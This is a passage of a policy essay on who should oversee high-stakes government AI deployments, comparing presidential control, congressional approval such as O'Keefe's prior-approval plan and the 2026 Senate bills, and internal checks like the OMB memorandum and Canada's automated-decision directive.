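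Defenders of executive control want advisers to speak freely in private. An adviser who thinks a model is too unreliable for a mission should be able to tell the president so, even if he has already praised it on television. If she expects a congressional committee to read her words aloud a month later, she may soften them or keep quiet. Presidents give the same reason when they refuse to let White House staff testify. On this view, the adviser answers to the president, who is accountable for the decision.

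Elena Kagan's *Presidential Administration* (2001) is the main scholarly argument that presidential control can increase accountability. Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, had worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House. Clinton issued public directives to agency heads, then announced the results as his own. Kagan thought this helped people see where a policy came from and whom to blame for it. She also argued that a president, elected by the whole country, has more reason than anyone else in government to care what the general public wants. She was writing about matters such as tobacco, guns and health care, so applying her argument to military AI stretches it.

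She compared presidential control with the alternative, in which appointees, permanent staff, interest groups and a few congressional committees steer an agency, and the committees' members rarely represent the country as a whole. She conceded that White House staff are unelected and usually have little public visibility. But committee chairs and agency heads rely on unelected staff too, and she found it hard to identify cases in which White House staff had pushed an agency far from the president's policies.

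Kagan supported presidential control of agencies on the condition that it be public, which matters a great deal for AI. She preferred Clinton's methods to Ronald Reagan's because Reagan had tried to keep his staff's influence over agencies confidential, and hidden control leaves a president freer to serve narrow interests. A president who publicly orders the Pentagon to use frontier models for a stated purpose meets her condition, but an adviser who privately phones a deputy secretary about a launch date does not.

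### What American constitutional law supports

The Constitution vests the executive power in the president and makes him commander-in-chief. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this lets him direct a decision that Congress has assigned to another official. On the conventional view, if a statute assigns a choice to the defence secretary, the secretary must make it. Kagan argued that courts should usually read such a statute as letting the president direct the secretary's choice. But she accepted that Congress could shield officials from presidential control, and she did not apply her rule to independent agencies.

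The Supreme Court has since gone much further. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

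On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts, who cited *The Federalist 70*, reasoned that the FTC does executive work because it enforces some 80 statutes, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises the president's power. He wrote that officials remain accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president has that power to dismiss.

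Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Sotomayor's objection that the majority had turned a duty to execute the laws faithfully into a licence to defy them. Kagan's vote is consistent with her article, which favoured presidential direction where Congress had not ruled it out.

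The decision makes it much harder for Congress to create an independent commission with the power to block high-stakes AI deployments. Such a commission would probably be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss any member who voted against him. The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so an office that only investigates and reports might keep its protection from dismissal.

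It also left open the status of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In a separate case, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while her lawsuit continues. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that the ruling was narrow and was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

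A president can replace a defence secretary who refuses to deploy a model, but the new secretary must obey the same statutes. In national security cases, though, judges often defer to the executive's view that it has obeyed them. Even Lin, who ruled against Hegseth, wrote that the government is "certainly owed deference" on such questions, and the D.C. Circuit showed it much more deference than she did.

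### How much an election can control

Voters in a presidential election have one vote to cover hundreds of issues. Someone who opposes AI surveillance may still vote for the president because of taxes, so the result doesn't show what voters think about surveillance. Kagan granted most of this, and thought claims of a popular mandate often had a "tinny timbre". None of the three elections before she wrote had given the winner a majority of the popular vote.

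She put more weight on what happens between elections, when presidents need public approval to get their policies adopted and so pay close attention to public opinion. That argument is plausible for a deployment that becomes a scandal. It is weaker for the 900 claimants in the benefits example, who are too few to affect a poll and may not know that a model flagged them. Defenders can fairly answer that voters also have to judge members of Congress on everything at once, and that they have no say over Amodei at all.

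Voters cannot judge a deployment they have never heard of. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* argues that if the public cannot check the safeguards on a classified AI system, oversight amounts to trusting the executive. Defenders of executive control reply that some secrecy is unavoidable, that the congressional intelligence committees can see classified information, and that serious abuses tend to become public. Kagan thought almost no exercise of presidential power could stay hidden for long.

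There is some evidence that career officials can act as a check on the elected executive. Lawfare recounts that in Trump's first term a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to his attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and impeachment proceedings followed. But this check depended on an official who saw what was happening and objected. Lawfare raises the concern that AI will displace career government staff. Replacing 50 analysts with a model would leave 50 fewer people who might notice an abuse and report it.

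Hamilton listed "a due dependence on the people" among the conditions that make a strong executive safe. But the Twenty-second Amendment prevents anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so Trump, now in his second term, cannot be re-elected. Kagan replied that second-term presidents still want to achieve things, help a chosen successor and protect their place in history. Voters can also punish the president's party in congressional elections.

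These incentives are real, but they weaken near the end of a president's time in office. Clinton issued a batch of unpopular pardons on his last day, and Kagan took the timing as a sign that public opinion had restrained him until then. Similarly, a surveillance system built in the final year of a term might come to light only after the president who ordered it has left.

Defenders find it harder to answer the objection that the executive often decides for itself what is lawful. Government lawyers can interpret a surveillance statute in a classified opinion, and an agency can act on that opinion for years before any court reviews it. In practice, "any lawful use" may mean any use the executive's own lawyers have approved.

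Ben Thompson concedes that the National Security Agency has been aggressive and creative in interpreting surveillance law, and that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a stand as Anthropic did. He is deeply uneasy about AI surveillance because many of the protections people thought they had came from the effort it took to spy on them. He proposes new legislation and stronger oversight by accountable bodies, with no veto for a company. His position is consistent, but it gives a large part of the decision to Congress.

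*Trump v. Slaughter* does not affect Congress's power over spending or its power to impeach. Congress can bar the Pentagon from spending money on a particular use of AI, and it can remove a president who abuses the technology. Defenders of executive control see these powers as a safeguard if elections fail to check the president.

These powers are hard to use, however. A president can veto a spending bill that contains a ban, although he then goes without the rest of the money. Removal takes two-thirds of the Senate, which acquitted Trump over Ukraine. Congress had both powers throughout the Anthropic dispute, yet Lawfare complained that a defence secretary and a chief executive haggled over the terms of military AI with "no democratic input".

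### From the battlefield to domestic surveillance

The case for executive control is strongest on the battlefield. A commander with minutes to decide whether to use a model against incoming missiles cannot wait for a vote, and announcing the plan would help the enemy. Voters usually learn if a war is going badly and know whom to blame. A president also has little to gain from a model that picks the wrong targets.

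Hamilton's argument about speed supports presidential control of particular operations much better than it supports presidential control of the standing rules. Hegseth's January memorandum set terms for all the Pentagon's future AI contracts, and nobody had to settle those terms in minutes. Congress could debate for months whether a model may select human targets while operations continued under the existing rules.

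Leaving the decision to the executive is harder to justify for benefits and other civilian services, which seldom need speed or secrecy. A president can still take public responsibility for the policy, as Clinton did with his directives. The main weakness of this argument is that the harm often falls on people with little influence over elections.

The argument is weakest for domestic surveillance, because the people under surveillance would be the voters who are supposed to keep the president in check. Amodei pointed out in his February statement, which Stratechery reprinted, that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Officials who can see which civil servants talk to which journalists might identify a whistleblower before the story is published.

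If a government uses a model against its political opponents, it can weaken the candidates voters would need to replace it. An election cannot justify leaving that decision to the president, because the decision affects whether the next election is fair. Speed and secrecy are poor reasons too, because although a bomb plot inside the country may call for both, a judge can issue a warrant in secret within hours.

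## The case for approval by the legislature

A judge who issues a warrant decides whether investigators may search one suspect's home or phone. If a model picked that suspect out of records on the whole population, the judge may never hear how, and nobody outside the executive has to approve the model. People who want Congress to have more say over government AI think such models should need legislators' approval.

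Supporters of a role for Congress differ over how much control it needs. Congress could pass laws that forbid or restrict particular uses. It could leave the choice to the executive but require the executive to inform it. Or it could ban the most dangerous uses and lift the ban for one system at a time, after examining how the executive plans to use that system. The bills senators wrote in 2026 mostly contain restrictions and reporting requirements, while approval in advance is still mainly a proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe.

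### Limits on particular uses

During the dispute with Anthropic, even the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, invoked the authority of Congress. Lawfare quotes his complaint that a company wanted to dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Yet the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, found that Congress had passed some reporting duties but no substantive rules about which uses of AI the military may pursue.

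Rozenshtein thinks a supplier's refusal cannot constrain the government for long, because another company will sell it a model without the restrictions. He also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a new president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it won't support asylum processing. Most would want that president to be free to do so. A statute, unlike a contract, would outlast a change of supplier or president. He suggests that Congress could specify which systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them.

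Daniel Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, worries more that contract pressure may drive some suppliers out of the federal market and lead others to strip out safeguards to stay in it. Castro, whose think tank is partly funded by companies, wants Congress to set the boundaries in statute and the Pentagon to publish detailed doctrine on human control and auditing. He would keep technical safeguards inside the models as a backstop. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

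The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* noted that when Hegseth's deadline expired in February, Congress's contribution seemed to be a letter from four senators urging both sides to keep talking. Bills followed in May and June. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them, whose only Republican sponsor is Tom Cotton.

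| Senate bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Testing and certification; sorts systems by how much human judgement they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Adam Schiff | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans AI in nuclear launch decisions, in tracking or profiling people in the United States, and in lethal force without appropriate human judgement |
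| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Audit records and notice to Congress for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Design, testing and training that keep commanders in control; retention of targeting records |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | Pentagon study of how AI affects operators' skills and judgement |

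Small differences in wording can change what these bills cover. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the "or", the definition might include a drone that only identifies targets, even if a soldier decides whether to fire.

Most of the bills rely on human control, but Just Security found that none of them fully defines it. The American military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations in a shift could satisfy a rule requiring human approval without really judging any of them. The bans also leave out most of the software that helps analysts find and propose targets, so Congress would forbid only the last step of a process that a model may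 already have shaped.

The principle has support in the White House. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports the treasury secretary's statement that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement. But a spoken understanding between two leaders does not legally bind American officers. Kelly's main bill would at least turn existing policy into law. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the provision he got into the Senate's defence bill codifies a 2023 Pentagon policy that a defence secretary could otherwise rewrite.

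### The defence authorisation acts

Bills like these rarely pass on their own, so sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the Pentagon policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, now law, mostly requires the Pentagon to organise itself and report to Congress. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act's main AI provisions include a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and a standard method for assessing the models already in use. The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pentagon must also notify the congressional defence committees when it waives its own directive on autonomous weapons. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says the notice must state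 the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. The act doesn't give Congress a say in whether to grant a waiver.

The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 would go much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that its AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed language. Section 1647 would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and targeting AI so that a commander can understand the situation, supervise the system and stop it. It also calls for realistic testing and a record of failures. The Senate version includes Slotkin's three bans but omits her waiver, which would have let the secretary permit autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained human.

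The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom to write its own rules. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update its directive to cover AI that materially influences decisions to use force, including the targeting software that most of the Senate's bans leave out. The House would also set up a programme for reporting AI failures and, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, a framework for deploying models faster.

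Neither version was law in early December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A week earlier, an attempt to open debate in the Senate had won 50 of the 60 votes it needed. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the Democrats' opposition was due to the Iran war and the size of the budget. Democratic votes over other matters therefore stalled AI provisions that had Democratic sponsors.

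The two committees' staffs have since been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a large package that might include it. Jackson Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the text was not yet public and that senators were still arguing over whether to cut off money for the war. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that work would then start over under committee leaders from the Democratic Party, which won both chambers in November.

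The Pentagon has not waited for Congress to decide. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo, also published on 3 December, that plans a new command for autonomous warfare by next October. Anyone who wants Congress to approve AI deployments has to account for the fact that it spent half a year without reaching a decision on rules many of its members support.

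### Telling Congress without asking it

Congress has decades of experience with laws that require notice but not consent. The best known governs covert action, meaning operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge. The president must sign a written finding that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. He normally reports it to the two intelligence committees before the operation begins, but they cannot veto it. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders. If he gives no notice beforehand, he must report in a timely fashion and explain the delay.

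A signed finding makes it hard for a president to blame subordinates later, which is useful when many officials contribute to a decision. But it doesn't guarantee that Congress learns of the decision in time. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding on secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Congress tightened the law in 1991.

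Arms export rules give Congress time to object to large sales. The executive must formally notify Congress before such a sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for close allies. Congress can then block the sale by joint resolution, subject to the president's veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

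Committee leaders have had more influence through an informal custom in which the State Department shows them a proposed arms sale first and waits for their agreement. Senator Robert Menendez used this custom to hold up the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. But the department can ignore it, as it did in February 2025 when it went ahead with sales to Israel that the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had not cleared.

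Notice about AI would probably work in much the same way. It would help legislators who already want to act, but it would not make the others pay attention. The committees that received Hegseth's thin letters about Anthropic asked for nothing more. Gillibrand's bill would also let the Pentagon delay notice of some uses if prompt disclosure could endanger national security. That exception is reasonable for an operation under way, but officials could stretch it to cover a standing capability.

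Some senators want penalties for ignoring Congress. Madeline Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, points to parts of the Senate bill that restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The executive can also make it harder for Congress to get information from sources outside the executive branch. An executive order issued in November requires companies with federal contracts to alert the White House if Congress questions them about that work, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter, *Banner Brief*.

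### How Congress can make its approval binding

Congress once had a quicker way to stop the executive. Many statutes delegated a power but let one chamber cancel a particular use of it by a vote. In 1975, for example, the House of Representatives overturned immigration officials' decision to suspend the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa. It did so without a vote in the Senate or the president's signature.

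In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the House could not overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a vote that changes people's legal rights is an act of legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president, who may veto it. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with clauses allowing such votes.

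Congress therefore cannot let the Senate, or an armed services committee, cancel an AI deployment by its own vote. The Coons-Reed bill may conflict with this limit. As Just Security describes it, the bill exempts certain weapons from review if the secretary finds them safer than the alternatives, humans supervise them continuously, and Congress is notified and does not object. If an objection took the form of a committee letter, the Pentagon would have no legal duty to obey it, although it might comply anyway because Congress controls its budget.

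Congress can avoid this problem by forbidding a use until a later statute allows it. Each approval must then pass both chambers and go to the president, as *Chadha* requires, so either chamber can prevent the deployment by not passing it. Opponents of an arms sale need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, whereas under such a ban the president would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to get approval.

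Congress can also make its approval a condition of funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency was developing Total Information Awareness, a project to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. In February 2003 Congress restricted the project's funding and barred any agency from deploying it without specific authorisation by law, with exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence on non-Americans. That autumn Congress cut off the project's money. But the same law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, so the public could not see all of what Congress had kept.

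Spending limits usually last a year, so the legislature has to keep renewing them. Congress has repeatedly renewed its ban on using federal money to bring Guantánamo detainees to the United States, and the prison was still open when Barack Obama left office, although he had promised to close it. When a power has an expiry date, the executive must ask for renewal instead. In 2015 a surveillance provision was about to expire, which pushed Congress to stop the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress had renewed the same provision in 2010 and 2011, but those deadlines did not help because most members knew little about how the government was using it before Edward Snowden's leak.

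The conditions Congress attaches to annual funding are also weaker if the Pentagon gets several years' money at once. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in a one-off package that the Senate could pass by simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators want to move part of the wider package into the regular annual bill, which would let Congress set terms more often.

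### O'Keefe's proposal

O'Keefe (2026) sets out the fullest plan for prior approval in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. He argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own consciences, must obey the law and can go to prison. A model built to obey would have none of these reasons to refuse. He thinks that if one system can do the work of a department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of department head, whom the Senate must confirm.

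O'Keefe also doubts that Congress can write enough rules in advance. A system that always obeys the law could still exploit gaps in it. AI companies deal with this partly by giving their models a general character as well as fixed prohibitions. Congress would struggle to define good character in a statute, but he thinks it could judge a particular system, much as senators judge nominees on their records.

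Under his plan, Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", the government functions in which AI would be illegal without specific approval. He models the ban on the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies would be exempt. The list omits battlefields abroad, where the case for executive control is strongest. It also omits benefits, so it would not help the 900 claimants.

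Congress would permit two categories from the start. The first is development and testing, which it would fund generously so that suppliers take part even though it might later refuse approval. The second is AI that seems unlikely to threaten liberty, perhaps including narrow systems built for a single task. This second exemption needs care, because a simple scoring program can also pick out the wrong people.

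To deploy anything else in a protected area, the executive would submit a proposal describing the models, their safeguards and their test results. The proposal would specify who may use the system, for what purposes and under whose oversight, and which changes the executive may make later. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill. If passed, the bill would approve that deployment on its stated conditions and leave the ban in place for every other system. Employees who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who wilfully helped them.

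O'Keefe thinks the strongest objection is that Congress is gridlocked, unpopular and short of technical knowledge. He answers that the alternative is worse, and that Congress has exercised detailed control before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major weapons purchases.

O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to provide expertise. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and he doesn't want the successor to depend on executive bodies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Because the new office would only advise legislators, *Trump v. Slaughter* doesn't threaten it. It would have separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts, so that each party would have advice it trusted. That might make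 members better informed without making them less partisan, since two staffs can interpret the same test results in opposite ways. O'Keefe concedes that the resources are "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

### Choosing whom to investigate

O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, public camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes. Suppose the Justice Department wants a frontier model to look for fraud this way and send 500 names a week to its investigators. The department would need a statute because the use is a criminal investigation and the model is not narrow.

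The department may build and test a prototype first. It tries the model on closed cases and briefs the judiciary committees. The research office asks for another test, in which staff compare files that are identical except for the person's political donations. The model flags donors to one party slightly more often, and the department has to fix this before it submits its proposal.

The committees then negotiate. They limit the system to suspected fraud above $100,000, remove donation records from its data and allow 200 named investigators to use it. An investigator must read the underlying records before opening a case. The system logs every search and sends a report to the committees each month. Approval ends after two years, or immediately if anyone turns off the logging. Both chambers pass the bill, and the president signs it.

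All this might take a year. Investigators could go on working as they do now, so the delay would let some fraud go undetected but probably wouldn't lead to any deaths. Congress could add an emergency clause for sudden threats. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, lets the attorney general authorise urgent surveillance at once if he applies to a court within seven days.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because fraudsters would avoid the department's exact warning signs if it published them. Congress could put those details in a classified annex and have cleared staff examine them, as O'Keefe proposes. The public statute would set out the purpose, the kinds of data and the limits. However, most members would still be voting on an annex they had not read.

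Four months later the supplier retires the model and offers a newer one. O'Keefe would let Congress approve security fixes and maintenance in advance and forbid riskier new uses. A replacement model falls between the two, because it might do the same job but pick different people. If every replacement needed a vote, the department would be stuck with old models, but if none did, the system Congress approved could soon be out of use. The statute could allow a replacement that passes the original tests, as long as the research office sees the results first.

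Then a White House adviser asks a supervisor to search for 20 journalists by name. Without the statute, the supervisor might have persuaded himself that the search was lawful, but the statute puts it plainly outside the approved purpose. He risks prosecution, and the search will appear in the next monthly report.

The threat of prosecution may be the weakest part of the plan, because the Justice Department would have to bring the case and the president could pardon the supervisor. O'Keefe compares the penalties he proposes to those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided. In 2014 the Pentagon moved five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar without giving Congress the 30 days' notice it had required. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the act, but nobody was prosecuted. The logs and the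 expiry date would protect Congress better, since neither depends on a prosecutor.

Approval also spreads the blame. If the system harms innocent people while following every condition, the president can say that Congress examined and approved it. Hamilton warned that shared power lets officials make this kind of excuse. The statute would at least divide responsibility in writing, with legislators answering for the conditions and the executive for following them.

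Congress must enact the ban before any of this can start, and a president who wants to decide alone would probably veto it. By 12 November, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Supporters would do better to attach the ban to a spending bill the president needs. Obama signed limits on Guantánamo that he opposed because Congress had attached them to such a bill.

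## The case for independent checks inside government

Congress can only restrict a system it knows about. Most members learned from Edward Snowden's leak how the National Security Agency was collecting phone records. Judge Lin read the Pentagon's emails because Anthropic had the money and the motive to sue. In both cases the officials had already acted. Some people therefore want the main check on high-stakes AI to come from officials inside the executive branch who hold security clearances, can read the files and can object before a system is deployed.

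Those officials would have to be separate from whoever wants the system, since a manager ordered to launch by a set date is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Dennis Thompson saw that this separation is difficult because overseers learn most by staying close to the people they watch. It is also difficult in the United States because the president can dismiss most overseers.

### Secret decisions and opaque systems

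The law professor Ashley Deeks, who worked as a National Security Council lawyer under Joe Biden, describes the problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). One box is the secrecy around national security work, and the other is AI itself, because even a model's users often cannot tell how it reached a result. Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and finds it most useful where it details how the two boxes together keep particular overseers from doing their jobs.

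A government lawyer who must decide whether an AI-assisted operation is legal will want to know what data trained the model, but that is hard to trace, especially if a contractor did the training. Legislators know even less. They may not learn how much a weapon was doing on its own when it failed, or that analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report. Deeks concludes that Congress may not even know which incidents to investigate.

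Many of her remedies still depend on Congress. She proposes a statute that would restrict high-risk national security AI, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require reports like those for covert action. She also wants a joint committee on AI. Within the executive branch, she suggests an expert oversight board with access to classified information, and "radical transparency" from agencies about why they use AI and how they test it.

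Patel agrees with much of this but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can report, but an AI model that helps run a battlefield headquarters may run continuously, so Congress would have to specify which of its thousands of outputs require notice. She also fears that agencies required to explain themselves would respond with boilerplate.

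Patel would strengthen the oversight offices agencies already have. Congress could set minimum staffing for them and let them report directly to its committees. It could also order agencies to review classified material on AI for release, as it has done with important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves certain national security surveillance. The released opinions, though partly blacked out, showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. She takes this as a sign that agencies could disclose more about their AI than people assume.

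The expert board would be harder to protect. It would probably be modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump dismissed that board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could probably shield a new board from such dismissals only if the board did nothing but investigate and report.

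### How the civilian rules work

Civilian agencies already have internal checks under Russell Vought's memorandum of April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the memorandum's guidance similar to that of the Biden memorandum it replaced, so the basic design has remained in place under presidents of both parties.

Vought requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. Before launch, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will review it again. The independent reviewer's comments go into the same file, and the person who accepts the risk must receive them before signing.

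The other five practices apply mainly once people are using the system. The agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in performance, train the staff who use it, and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment. For the 900 claimants in the benefits example, the appeal matters most. But the duty applies only "when appropriate", and the department may rely on its existing appeals process. If that process takes months, the claimants will still be late with their rent.

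The memorandum allows testing by outputs alone, which offers limited reassurance when an agency buys an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps without prompting. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press, for *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

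The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. Each waiver therefore leaves a named official's reasons on file, although a department under pressure could interpret "critical operations" broadly.

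Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. They must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Vought does not require them to publish the test results or the impact assessment, so a reporter could learn that the benefits department has a fraud detector but not how often it is wrong.

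These rules provide the actor and the forum that Bovens's test requires, but the forum is OMB, which is part of the White House. A president who wants faster adoption also controls the office that checks whether agencies adopted AI carefully. The memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights, so anyone who sued would have to rely on another law.

The checks inside each department have a similar problem. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They also set up the independent reviews and decide on waivers. Large departments must also have an AI governance board that includes privacy and civil rights officials, but its chair must be a deputy secretary or an official of equal rank. In the benefits example, the deputy secretary who approved the fraud detector might well chair the board. Patel considers separating the job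 of promoting AI from the job of checking it, but worries that colleagues would then leave the checker out of meetings.

The Department of Homeland Security shows how much can depend on one official, the chief AI officer. The department's AI directive forbids staff to rely solely on AI to arrest people, search them or deny them government benefits. A revision in autumn 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including these prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult others and record the reasons, and a waiver cannot override the law or governmentwide policy such as Vought's.

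### What inventories and auditors show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked the inventories and reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Some didn't say whether a system was still an idea or already in operation.

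The number of AI uses at 11 agencies that GAO examined in 2025 nearly doubled in a year, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. A small office that reviewed each new system carefully in 2023 would have struggled to do so a year later.

These figures measure whether agencies know and report which AI systems they have. They provide little evidence about whether anybody tested the systems properly, because Vought gave agencies until April 2026 to document the seven practices. An agency can list all its systems accurately and still use a fraud detector that flags the wrong people.

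### Canada's ladder of approval

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department answers a long questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system on one of four levels. Systems at higher levels could do more harm and need approval from someone more senior.

| Level | Expected effect on people | Who makes the final decision in each case | Who must approve the system |
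|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide | No approval needed from the top of the department |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide | No approval needed from the top of the department |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

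Vought's rule, by contrast, can leave approval to a manager who is in no position to refuse. A Canadian deputy head can refuse more easily and also has to answer questions from parliamentary committees. At the top level, ministers make the decision and answer to parliament themselves. If stopping disability payments counted as Level III, the head of the benefits department could not claim that junior staff had made the decision.

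Canada also requires departments to publish the results of the questionnaire, while American agencies do not have to publish their assessments. In the spring of 2024, fewer than 20 Canadian results were public, although a register compiled by the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government. The public could therefore see the assessments for only a small part of the government's AI. This does not prove that departments broke the rules, because many of the tools fell outside the directive, which covers administrative decisions and does not apply retroactively to older systems.

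The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so officials who want to avoid needing the minister's approval have a reason to score their system low. The directive also does not cover national security systems, where ministers' approval might matter most.

### Which rules cover national security systems

The United States had separate rules for those systems until June 2026. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI every year. Oversight staff had to report annually to the heads of their agencies, with unclassified versions for the public as far as practicable. Patel had wanted to build on both requirements. The White House rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in NSPM-11.

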